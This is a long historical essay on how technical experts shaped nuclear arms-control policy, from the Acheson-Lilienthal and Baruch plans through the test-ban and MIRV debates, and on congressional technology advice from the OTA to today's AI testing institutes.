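Most people who thought about control in 1945 imagined a treaty that outlawed the bomb and inspectors who enforced it. The consultants started with the same idea but gave it up because they had learned that much of the production process, including the mines, separation plants and reactors, can be the same for power and for weapons. An inspector at a lawful plant would therefore have to judge what its operators intended.

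Inspection would also require a huge amount of work. The report cites an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, a factory that separates the explosive form of uranium by forcing a gas through fine barriers. The inspectors would have to check staff as well as instruments, and they would need to know as much as the operators, since nobody can search intelligently for a factory whose working principle he has never heard of. The consultants doubted that able scientists would take such a job, and expected it to attract the sort of men who had once joined Prohibition squads.

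They proposed instead an international Atomic Development Authority, which would itself mine and enrich uranium, make plutonium and do any research on atomic explosives, since these were the dangerous activities. Countries could do safer work under licence, such as medical research and running certain kinds of power reactor. Inspectors would no longer have to guess at a government's motives, because opening a uranium mine would break the treaty whatever the reason for it. Other countries would therefore have a warning long before there was a bomb. Because the authority would do its own research, its staff would also recognise new methods when they appeared.

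The transition was harder to design because the United States would have to give away knowledge before it could be sure of the result. The report proposed releasing information in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the facts other governments needed to discuss the plan might save a well-equipped rival as much as one year in five. The committee did not say when the United States would stop making bombs.

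This is good evidence that technical knowledge can improve a proposal. The consultants had expected only to list some alternatives with their faults, but they ended with a plan that none of them had held at the start. They believed that other laymen with expert help would have the same experience, and urged anyone responsible for political action to test the conclusions in this way. Their own agreement supports that belief less than they thought. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* credits the central idea to Oppenheimer's lead, so the other four consultants were agreeing with the man who had taught them.

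Their teacher could also be too hopeful. Much of the "safe" category depended on denaturing, which meant adding something to uranium or plutonium that made it useless for bombs but still usable as fuel. Publication raised so many questions that General Groves called together leading project scientists to examine the claim, as a Department of State press release on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) announced in April. Wu wrote in 1972 that denaturing had still not been demonstrated in practice. Diluted uranium works as reactor fuel and can't be used in a bomb unless somebody enriches it again, but engineers never found an equally good way to denature plutonium.

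The consultants were also optimistic that rich uranium ore would be found in only a limited number of places, which would keep the authority's task manageable. Fred Searls, a mining engineer who joined the American negotiating team, doubted this. Prospectors later found uranium where nobody had expected it.

### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan because many members of Congress trusted him. They feared that the administration would give the bomb away, and Baruch assured senators in writing that the United States would disclose nothing without safeguards and make no agreement without the consent of Congress.

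The consultants and Acheson's committee declined to stay on under Baruch, partly because they wanted to be free to criticise him. John Hancock, Baruch's deputy, was content to lose them because he thought scientists brought the inflexibility of their field into politics. The two groups met a few times, but the men who now made policy had not been through the seven weeks of study, and the report alone did not have the same effect on them.

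Hancock thought that international ownership of mines violated the rights of private enterprise, and mining executives lobbied Baruch against it. Baruch replaced ownership of ore in the ground with a vaguer "dominion", and relied more on licences and free access for inspectors. He also added penalties for any country that broke the treaty, which no permanent member of the UN Security Council could use its veto to escape. According to the Department of Energy, the consultants had deliberately left enforcement out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Acheson thought the new clause would add nothing to the treaty and would make Soviet acceptance almost impossible. If a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to fight it, whatever the text said about voting.

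Historians differ on how much Baruch changed the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. The Department of Energy regards enforcement as his one major change, while Wu also describes a broader shift from ownership towards control over national activities.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of an agreement, then work out supervision. He would not give up the veto, and in July he rejected the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

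Much of the dispute was over which steps would come first. Under the American plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the authority was in place, while the Soviet Union would have to open its territory and stop its own programme. *The Beginnings of the Cold War*, a short history, gives this as the reason for the refusal, and notes that the United States tested a bomb on 1 July, seventeen days after Baruch's speech. Access was another obstacle, because foreign geologists travelling through the Soviet Union would have seen how badly the war had damaged it. One historian whom Wu quotes thinks the regime saw Western ignorance of its weakness as one of its greatest assets.

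The original plan, which lacked Baruch's clause on the veto, would probably have failed too. The consultants' central idea was international ownership, which Gromyko called "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable".

Technical study nevertheless brought the two sides closer than anything else did. A scientific committee of the UN commission, with a Soviet member, examined whether control was possible and deliberately left politics aside. In the autumn of 1946 it reported that it could find no basis in the known facts for thinking that effective control was technically unfeasible. The Soviet member added that these conclusions were "hypothetical and conditional" because the information was incomplete. His reservation was reasonable, since nearly all the information came from what the United States had chosen to publish. The scientists had answered the question put to them, but their governments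 remained as far apart as before.

The commission voted on 30 December 1946. (The Department of Energy dates the vote to 31 December, when the report went to the Security Council.) In *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, Kihss (1946) reported from the meeting that ten countries approved the commission's report, including the ban on vetoes over punishment, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Truman called the result "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal" in his *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*. The vote had little practical value because the Soviet Union, the only country whose consent mattered, had withheld it. Five days earlier, Soviet physicists in Moscow had started their first nuclear reactor.

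### The Soviet bomb and the historians' dispute

Talks continued until the commission declared an impasse in May 1948. By then the scientists had lost some of their standing in Washington. On 1 March 1948 the House Committee on Un-American Activities publicly attacked Condon, who had taught physics to McMahon's senators. *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty* (Wang, 2001) describes this as the start of the most public political attack on a scientist in the Cold War up to that time.

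Historians still disagree about whether an agreement was ever possible. The Department of Energy holds that the Soviet side never showed any intention to negotiate seriously, and cites a Soviet diplomat who privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies without outside control. David Holloway, who worked from Soviet sources in the 1990s, likewise concluded that Stalin was determined to have his own bomb. Wu puts more of the blame on the United States, for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed from an agreement. Barton Bernstein argued in the 1970s that neither government would take the risks the other required.

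Bernstein's view fits the evidence best. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb before Baruch presented his plan, and better American diplomacy probably would not have stopped it. But nobody can be certain, because the United States never offered a date for giving up its own bombs. Either way, a lack of knowledge about physics was not what prevented an agreement.

Ignorance may have mattered more when officials estimated how long the American monopoly would last. In 1945 Bush and Conant thought the Soviet Union would need three or four years to build a bomb, and Groves thought twenty. Conant called Groves's figure "highly unsafe". Byrnes nevertheless told Baruch's team in 1946 that the Russians knew little about atomic energy. Officials who expected a long monopoly had less reason to make concessions, although Wu admits it is hard to say how much these estimates influenced policy.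 More physics lessons would not have settled the question, which depended on Soviet factories, uranium and spies.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. A history from the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge calls the information the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed to Moscow a key factor in Soviet progress. The American weapons scientist Herbert York, whom Wu quotes, was less sure, because Soviet engineers later did excellent work in other fields and anything is easier once someone has shown it can be done. Truman announced the test on 23 September, and in November the UN General Assembly suspended the commission's work.

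## Test-ban and missile talks, 1958 to 1972

After the Baruch Plan failed, American and Soviet diplomats disagreed for another decade about whether inspection or a ban should come first. In 1957 both governments began to discuss the more limited goal of halting nuclear tests. Fallout had made testing unpopular. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb with the energy of 15 million tons of TNT had contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

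President Eisenhower wanted scientists to meet before diplomats. In April 1958 he told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that technical studies were "the necessary preliminaries" to putting a political decision into effect, according to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998). Khrushchev objected that technical experts could not solve political problems, but he agreed to the meeting in May. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, said he did not expect the American scientists to need any political guidance. The Soviet government evidently saw the meeting differently. It sent a very senior diplomat with its scientists, while the State Department sent three fairly junior observers.

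### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva for the Conference of Experts from 1 July to 21 August 1958. They agreed fairly easily on how to detect tests in the air and the sea. An explosion in the atmosphere produces a pressure wave, a radio pulse and radioactive debris, and underwater instruments can pick up even a small explosion in the ocean from 10,000 kilometres away. But if a bomb is buried deeply enough to trap the debris, distant instruments can detect only its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

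The experts relied on the P-wave, the fastest seismic wave and so the first to reach a station. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground at some stations first moves down. A clear downward "first motion" at any station therefore meant an earthquake. The method could not prove that an event was an explosion, because background noise might hide an earthquake's downward movement or there might be no station where it occurred.

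There was very little data to test this on. The United States had fired only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, the Rainier test of September 1957, with a yield equal to 1,700 tons of TNT (the Hiroshima bomb's was about 15,000). Public information about that test was poor. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected Rainier no more than 400 kilometres away. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording from Alaska.

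### The network of control posts

The size of the monitoring network depended on the smallest explosion it had to identify. Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation, first proposed 100 to 110 posts. Two American physicists worked out a counterproposal that required a clear first motion at five stations for each event. They calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations worldwide. Fedorov indicated that the Soviet Union would not accept a network of that size.

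William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise network designed around five-kiloton explosions, and the conference adopted it. The network would have about ten ships and 160 to 170 land posts, 15 to 20 of them in the Soviet Union. Each land post would have about ten seismometers and about 30 specialists. The experts expected the network to identify at least 90% of earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more, leaving 20 to 100 unidentified events a year for inspectors to visit. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* reported that a team might have to search 40 to 80 square miles for each event. The team would look for signs such as recently used tunnels, and might have to drill hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample.

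The Soviet delegation made real concessions to reach this agreement. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account for American intelligence officers, lists the principle of inspection, the foreign-staffed posts, and the foreign observers on flights that would collect debris over Soviet territory. Many American delegates had arrived suspecting that Moscow wanted a system it could cheat. But the Soviet side pressed for a network sensitive enough to catch one-kiloton tests, and the Western delegates Scoville spoke to about this changed their minds. He had little reason to flatter the Soviet Union in a restricted document, so his account is good evidence that the technical talks reduced mistrust.

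The experts did not settle who would order an inspection. Western delegates wanted one after every suspicious event, whereas the Soviet delegates wanted each case decided by a commission on which every member had a veto. The delegates did discuss deliberate evasion. They argued about whether shielding could suppress a bomb's radio pulse, and Western experts warned that a country could falsify its own seismic records. Critics such as the physicist Edward Teller, a prominent opponent of a ban, therefore overstated their case when they complained that the conference had ignored evasion. On 22 August, the day after the conference closed, Eisenhower proposed that formal negotiations begin on 31 October and offered to suspend American tests for a year.

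### New data and the "big hole"

In October 1958, just before those negotiations opened, the United States ran the Hardtack II test series, which included several underground explosions. Senior officials met on 30 December to hear the results. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that the seismic signals were only about 60% as strong as Rainier had led scientists to expect, and that the first motion was harder to see. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so weaker signals meant that many more earthquakes would resemble an explosion of a given size. A group of seismologists concluded, from data it admitted were inadequate, that the Geneva estimates for five kilotons applied "more nearly to about 20 KT".

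Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, asked how airtight a control system had to be. Seismologists could tell him how likely a network was to miss a test, but not how much risk the country should accept. The president's science advisers suggested ways to improve the network, such as putting 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten. Averaging their readings reduces random noise by a factor of the square root of their number, so ten times as many would make the signal about three times clearer. The Atomic Energy Commission preferred to begin with a ban on atmospheric tests only, which would avoid the problem of detecting underground tests.

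American negotiators gave the new findings to their Soviet counterparts on 5 January 1959. The Soviets treated the experts' report as binding and refused for months to consider the new findings. Meanwhile, Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year, rather than 20 to 100, would look like five-kiloton explosions.

Another difficulty came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. At Teller's suggestion, the physicist Albert Latter and his colleagues had studied how a country might muffle a test. A bomb that explodes in tightly packed rock crushes the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the hot gas expands before it reaches the walls, so the pressure on them is low enough for the rock to flex and spring back. Latter calculated that this "decoupling" could weaken the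 signal by a factor of up to 300, so that a 300-kiloton explosion might look like a one-kiloton explosion. An official American panel thought a tenfold reduction in apparent yield was more likely.

Soviet experts finally discussed both problems with American and British scientists in November and December 1959. Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported a test ban, helped present the decoupling theory and later recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned" by it. One Soviet scientist replied that a cavity would make essentially no difference, and another said it might even strengthen the signal. Richards and Zavales write that the Soviet side eventually accepted the theory but doubted that anyone could make it work, whereas Barth writes that they dismissed it as speculation.

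The two delegations disagreed about how strong a seismic signal a given bomb produced. The American scientists fitted the data with M = 3.65 + log Y, where M is seismic magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. The Soviet scientists left out some measurements, recalculated others and got M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. For a one-kiloton explosion, the formulas gave magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. The American delegation estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were larger than such an explosion, while the Soviet delegation estimated 3,000. A 1981 study of the Nevada site put the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion at 3.92, about halfway between the two predictions.

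Barth found no evidence in the records that either government had told its scientists to distort their findings. Still, every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was desirable. The data were uncertain enough that competent people could defend what their governments wanted.

### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

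In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban all tests in the atmosphere and oceans, and underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which American experts took to mean about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union largely accepted this in March, provided that both sides also stopped smaller tests for a time. Neither government knew then that magnitude 4.75 corresponded to about ten kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 at the main Soviet test site, where the rock transmits seismic waves more efficiently. The limit would therefore have restricted the Soviet Union much more than the United States. The rule could still have worked, since both sides could measure magnitude even if they misjudged the yields.

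The negotiators then could not agree on inspections. In 1961 the United States wanted 20 a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. That August the Soviet government announced it would resume testing, and the Geneva conference ended in January 1962 without an agreement.

American research was meanwhile making detection look easier. By the summer of 1962, seismologists had cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. After the Cuban missile crisis in October, both sides were more willing to compromise. President Kennedy reduced his demand to eight to ten inspections, but Khrushchev would accept only two or three. The dispute had started over measurable error rates, but seismologists could not explain why the Soviets would tolerate three inspections yet regard eight as espionage.

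Kennedy also needed two thirds of the votes in the Senate for any treaty. Richards and Zavales judge that a comprehensive ban lacked enough support there even if the two leaders had agreed on a number of inspections. In hearings in March 1963, Romney said decoupling could weaken a test's seismic signal by a factor of 200. On 2 July Khrushchev announced he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, and negotiators in Moscow agreed a text between 15 and 25 July. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and any others that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. The Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19, after the military chiefs had made their support conditional on an extensive programme of underground tests.

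The experts of 1958 deserve some credit for the 1963 test-ban treaty. They had agreed that they could detect tests in the air and the sea, and the treaty bans both. But it includes none of the control posts they designed, because each government relied on its own instruments. Eisenhower had proposed a ban on atmospheric and ocean tests in April 1959, when scientists already knew how to detect them, and Khrushchev had rejected it. The main change by 1963 was therefore in what American and Soviet leaders wanted.

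The case that expertise supplied new grounds for delay is stronger for underground tests. Because Eisenhower had made technical agreement a condition of political talks, opponents of a ban could use each new uncertainty against it. The problems were real, though. The Rainier data were too limited, and Bethe defended the decoupling theory even though doing so went against his own political interest. A lower standard of proof might have allowed a wider treaty, but only if Moscow had also accepted more inspections or Washington had accepted fewer.

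Some of the expert advice was also badly wrong. Romney had told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists put the number at about zero, because they had found that earthquakes produce much stronger surface waves than explosions with P-waves of the same strength. One of the first studies to show this appeared on 1 June 1963, six weeks before the Moscow talks. A senator who had carefully studied the official testimony would have been too pessimistic about detecting tests.

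The later success mostly concerned tests that nobody was trying to hide. Decoupling, which muffles an explosion by setting it off in a cavity, remained possible in theory but proved difficult. An American project to muffle an explosion of just 100 tons had exceeded its $3.2 million budget by 1965 without starting to dig the cavity. Governments carried out over 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the treaty, about one a week.

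### Missiles with several warheads

The missile talks involved much less scientific doubt. A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, lets one missile deliver several nuclear warheads to widely separated targets. The missile carries a platform, sometimes called a "bus", which changes course slightly between releases so that each warhead falls towards its own target. Older multiple-warhead missiles dropped all their warheads on one target.

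In the summer of 1969 a subcommittee of the House of Representatives spent eight days questioning 15 witnesses about MIRV. Its report, *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, 1969), shows clearly what legislators could know at the time. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, told them that the Soviet Union was building anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) to shoot down incoming warheads. He argued that if one defensive explosion could destroy a whole cluster of warheads, the United States had to spread its warheads out to be sure it could retaliate. Critics replied that existing American missiles could already overwhelm the Soviet defences.

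The critics expected MIRV to work, and thought its effectiveness made it dangerous. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker must aim two warheads at a silo to be confident of destroying it. With one warhead per missile, destroying the other side's force would take 2,000 missiles, twice as many as the attacker has. With three accurate warheads per missile, it would take 667, and the attacker would have 333 left. In a crisis, each side would then have a reason to fire before it lost its own missiles.

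MIRV also threatened arms control. Senator Edmund Muskie explained in the Congressional Record that satellites let each country count the other's launchers but not the warheads inside a missile. Each could, however, observe the other's flight tests, so a ban on testing was much easier to check than a ban on deployment. This was true only until one country had tested its MIRVs enough to trust them. After that, its rival would have to assume that it was deploying them.

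The subcommittee called this the "point of no return". In October 1969 it found no firm evidence that either side had reached that point, but warned that very little time remained because American development tests were due to end in June 1970. Although 113 House members had sponsored resolutions for a moratorium, the subcommittee advised against passing one. It wanted the president's negotiators to seek a mutual freeze in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union, and feared that a resolution might hinder them.

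### The Senate's vote and the deployment

Senator Edward Brooke had proposed a similar moratorium in the summer of 1969, with the support of more than 40 colleagues. By the following April his proposal had become Senate Resolution 211, which urged both countries to suspend deployment of all new strategic weapons, offensive and defensive. On 8 April 1970, Herbert York explained to senators how ABM and MIRV deployments would affect the talks (York, 1970, *Statement by Herbert F. York Before the Subcommittee on Arms Control*). The full Senate adopted the resolution the next day by 72 votes to 6. In an appeal printed in the Congressional Record (1970), the Senate's Democratic leadership argued that both countries already had enough strategic weapons and that new ones would complicate SALT.

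| Date | Event | Months before or after the Senate's vote |
|---|---|---|
| 16 August 1968 | First American flight tests of Minuteman III and Poseidon, the missiles built to carry MIRVs | about 20 before |
| 17 November 1969 | SALT opens in Helsinki | about 5 before |
| 9 April 1970 | Senate adopts Resolution 211 | – |
| 16 April 1970 | SALT resumes in Vienna | one week after |
| June 1970 | First Minuteman III missiles enter service | about 2 after |
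| 31 March 1971 | First submarine patrol with Poseidon | about 12 after |
| 26 May 1972 | Nixon and Brezhnev sign the SALT I agreements | more than 25 after |

The first missiles were deployed about two months after the Senate voted for restraint, so President Nixon may seem to have ignored the vote. He was legally free to do so because the resolution was only advice. Congress could have refused to pay for the missiles, but most of the senators who backed the resolution did not have to risk a weapons programme to vote for it.

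The vote also arguably came too late. Engineers had been flight-testing the missiles for 20 months and had nearly finished. Talks might have begun much earlier, but the Johnson administration postponed them after the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia on 20 August 1968, four days after the first test flights. By 1970 a mutual freeze on testing would have left the Soviet Union without a weapon that the United States had almost mastered.

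The proposals in Vienna reflected this imbalance. The American delegation offered to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, but demanded on-site inspection, which the House subcommittee had already said Moscow would almost certainly oppose. The Soviet delegation offered to ban production and deployment while still allowing tests. Continued testing would have let Soviet engineers catch up, and American satellites could not have verified the ban. Neither side accepted the other's terms.

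The Senate was therefore too late for an equal bargain with the Soviet Union, but in time to delay American deployment while the two sides talked. Nixon chose not to wait. The history *Diverting the Arms Race* calls the policy a "MIRV mistake" by Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger. Kissinger told reporters in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of a world with MIRVs more carefully in 1969 and 1970. This may have been a convenient account of a decision he would have made anyway. If he meant it, he had missed an argument that ordinary members of Congress had published in a ten-page report.

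In May 1972 a treaty restricted each country to two ABM sites and an interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years, but neither limited MIRVs. Muskie pointed out in the Congressional Record that, with missile defences limited, the original reason for MIRV had largely disappeared, but the American programme continued. In 1969 the House Committee on Foreign Affairs had published a warning that limits on launchers alone might only redirect the arms race, and that the Soviet Union's larger missiles would eventually give it the advantage in warheads. The Soviet Union began flight tests of MIRVs in 1973 and deployed them in the mid-1970s, with up to ten warheads on its largest missiles, compared with three on the American Minuteman III.

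## Technical advice for legislators and the evidence that it works, 1972 to 2026

A House subcommittee studying multiple warheads in 1969 heard from 15 witnesses, including the Pentagon's head of research, who wanted the weapon. Members of Congress had complained for years about depending on such experts. In 1963 Senator Bartlett of Alaska told colleagues that committees often got their expert advice from the scientists who had devised a programme and would spend the money. During the House debate of 1972, Representative Mosher said that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by experts from the executive agencies. That October Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), with its own staff, to give Congress early warning of what new technologies might do.

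### How the office worked

A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed the OTA. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* lists who could ask for a study: the chair of a committee, the board, or the office's director after consulting the board. A chair could also pass on a request from the committee's senior minority member. But *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, quotes a Senate aide who said that OTA staff were continually "lobbying" legislators to request studies.

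Staff at the Office of Technology Assessment first checked whether they had the money and skills for a study, and whether interest in it was broad and bipartisan. If the board approved the proposal, a small team recruited an advisory panel of 12 to 20 scientists, engineers and representatives of affected groups. The panel usually met three times, to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. The office wanted its panels to disagree and, according to its publication *The Assessment Process*, did not try to bring them to a consensus. Contractors did much of the detailed analysis. As many as 75 to 100 outsiders might then review the draft before the director and the board approved its release. Reports set out options with their likely consequences and left the choice to Congress.

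A full assessment took one to two years, ran to 200 or 300 pages and cost about $500,000 in the early 1980s, when the office finished 15 to 20 a year. Between assessments, its staff testified, briefed members and wrote shorter papers. The office produced about 750 publications of all kinds over its lifetime. Its budget grew from $2 million in the 1974 financial year to $21.3 million in 1995. By then it had about 200 staff, many of them on temporary appointments for a single study. More than half of the research staff had doctorates, and nearly 5,000 outsiders a year took part in panels and workshops.

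### Assessing Reagan's missile defence

The office's hardest test came from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's 1983 programme to develop a shield against ballistic missiles. Ashton Carter, a physicist who had once worked at the OTA and much later became secretary of defense, studied the programme's most ambitious part, lasers and other beam weapons in space. *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984) was a background paper, so it did not need the board's approval before release. It cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 that the director could spend without asking the board. At a Senate hearing in April 1984, the director, John Gibbons, read out long passages. He said the prospect of a successful defence was "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation".

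The Defense Department asked Gibbons to withdraw the paper because of its "numerous errors". He sent it to three outside experts, who advised him to keep it. Warner objected that all three opposed missile defence, although one was a retired Air Force general and another a former under secretary of defense. Warner's complaint about secrecy was stronger. Carter, who held a high security clearance, had visited a weapons laboratory, and an Army official had warned him and his manager that the draft contained sensitive material from other departments. Neither asked those departments to clear it. This gave senators who supported the programme a reason to distrust the office, though it doesn't show that Carter was wrong about the physics.

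In late 1985 Congress passed a law ordering a fuller study and asking whether anyone could write the necessary software. The panel of 18 included executives from defence contractors and David Parnas, a computer scientist who had publicly attacked the programme. The programme's chief scientist attended as an observer. In January 1987 the office held one workshop on how the Soviet Union might respond and another on software.

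The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) concluded that, under optimistic assumptions, a first version of the missile shield might be deployable between 1995 and 2000. It would destroy anywhere from a few Soviet long-range warheads to "a modest fraction" of them. Soviet rockets carrying nuclear explosives could threaten the satellites it relied on. The study also warned that if both countries put such defences in space, each might gain by striking the other's first, a problem much like the one multiple warheads had created. The programme's managers had not seriously studied that situation.

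The software was difficult to test because programmers find many mistakes by running a program under real conditions, and nobody could rehearse a Soviet nuclear attack. When the findings became public, the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* said the system would likely "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time it was used. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, which rejected the finding, described it as a "significant probability" of such a failure. A legislator who read only the newspaper would have seen a stronger claim than the one Heritage disputed.

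Congress received the Office of Technology Assessment's secret report on the Strategic Defense Initiative at the end of August 1987, more than four years after Reagan announced the programme. The public version followed in May 1988, after months of argument with the Defense Department over classification. The department still blocked three chapters on how an enemy might defeat the shield. The office protested that withholding them hid nothing adversaries didn't already know and "stifles rational public debate". Congress had its own experts but still needed the executive's permission to discuss their findings publicly.

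The United States never deployed the shield Reagan described. The study may have strengthened the sceptics in Congress, but the cost of the system and the end of the Cold War would have weakened the case for it anyway.

### The closure and the arguments over it

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising smaller government. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* records that the Senate Republican Policy Committee wanted to abolish the office and thought the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of its duties. Representative Packard, who managed the spending bill in the House, called the office's staff "good, solid professionals" but said other agencies did the same work. Congress ended the office's funding in 1995, apart from $3.6 million to close it down.

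Senator Inouye replied that the General Accounting Office, one of the proposed replacements, consisted of "auditors and accountants, not scientists". In a later defence, the engineer Jon Peha pointed out that the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, usually bring experts to a consensus and recommend what Congress should do, whereas many members want a trustworthy account of their options. Some Republicans also wanted to keep the advisory work. Representative Houghton proposed moving most of the analysts and money to the Congressional Research Service, and Representative Hyde calculated that this would cut the budget by 32%. The House adopted a transfer, but a Senate committee thought it would harm the research service, and the final law left it out.

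The Office of Technology Assessment was accused of bias as early as 1977, when a Republican resigned from its board, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy dominated the office. Critics on the left called it a rubber stamp for the White House. In 1988 Senator Helms called its work on missile defence "pernicious and distorted". Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, later answered that the analysts had seen the technology would not work as its supporters claimed, "so they said so". A body that assesses a weapon the president favours will probably be accused of bias however carefully it works. The two parties had equal seats on the board, but this did not protect the office once the majority in Congress wanted to close it.

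The most damaging criticism came from Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, who said that reports often arrived after Congress had decided. Saving $21 million from a federal budget of about $1.5 trillion was a weak reason to close the office, but a late report can be useless however little it costs. Delay would matter more for AI, because at the rate that Bengio and colleagues cite, the difficulty of the software tasks AI agents can manage would grow almost sixfold during an 18-month study. Some findings would still hold after that time. The point about testing missile-defence software was as true in 1988 as in 1983, because it concerned what engineers could check and not how fast their computers were.

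### What replaced it

Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, and members have tried several times to fund it again. In 2019 the House voted $6 million for it, but the final act left the money out. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment to Keep up with Science* argued for reviving the office because Congress had made only small steps towards understanding half a century of inventions. In 2026 the office still has no funding.

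The Office of Technology Assessment's work has gone mainly to what is now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose staff Inouye dismissed as accountants. In 2001 Congress told the GAO to spend up to $500,000 of its budget on a trial assessment. Three senators asked for a study of border-control technologies, and the GAO agreed to assess fingerprints and similar identifiers. Between 2002 and April 2020 it published 16 technology assessments, about as many as the old office finished in one year. In 2019 it set up a team for science, technology assessment and analytics, with 49 staff and plans for as many as 140. The team has since studied generative AI, including its commercial uses and its demand for electricity and water. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting the GAO's whole budget by about half, but Congress kept it close to its previous level.

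More reports will not help much if nobody in Congress has time to use them. According to a Congressional Research Service summary, a 2019 National Academy of Public Administration study for Congress found that committee staff had fallen by 38% between 1981 and 2015. Hearings had fallen by 63% between the 1979–80 and 2015–16 Congresses. Members can still summon experts directly, as senators did in their 2023 AI forums, but they need staff to prepare the questions. The academy therefore recommended an office of science advisers inside Congress, alongside a stronger GAO team. It did not assess whether to revive the OTA, because Congress had declined to do so for 25 years.

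Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology follows a cheaper model. It began in 1989, and Parliament made it permanent in 2001. A board of outside experts and members of both houses oversees it. Its best-known product is a four-page briefing, for which an adviser or a visiting doctoral student reads the research, interviews specialists from universities, industry and government, and sends a draft out for review. This takes months rather than years, and a busy member may read the result. But four pages leave little room for original analysis, and the office could not have carried out anything like the missile-defence study. The office still operates and covers AI among many other subjects.

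### Fellows and the people who pay them

Another approach is to place an expert in a legislator's office. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to work in Congress since 1973, and TechCongress has sent technologists since 2016. A fellow typically spends about a year drafting questions and bills, meeting lobbyists and explaining technical claims. The programme or its donors cover the salary, so the member pays little or nothing.

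This arrangement became controversial in October 2023, when Politico reported on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which had placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Much of its money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Critics said the fellows would focus Congress on speculative dangers and steer it towards licensing rules that could favour the leading AI companies. Horizon said it did not direct its fellows' work for their host offices. In December Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for a group of AI fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

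Neither report showed that the money had changed a particular bill, and a donor's opinions do not make a fellow's advice wrong. The worry is that a member who depends on one technical adviser, much like Acheson at Oppenheimer's blackboard, cannot easily tell which parts of the advice other experts would dispute. Congress could remove most of the conflict of interest by paying for the posts itself. Private money has remained important to these programmes because congressional offices have small budgets and technologists can earn far more elsewhere.

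### AI testing institutes

Since 2023 several governments have also set up institutes that test AI models. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States created one with the same name inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed. Unlike the OTA, these institutes can run experiments on the technology itself, sometimes before a company releases it. They might ask a model to help with a cyberattack or a dangerous biological procedure, then measure how far it gets and whether its safeguards hold. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the American institute access to new models before and after release.

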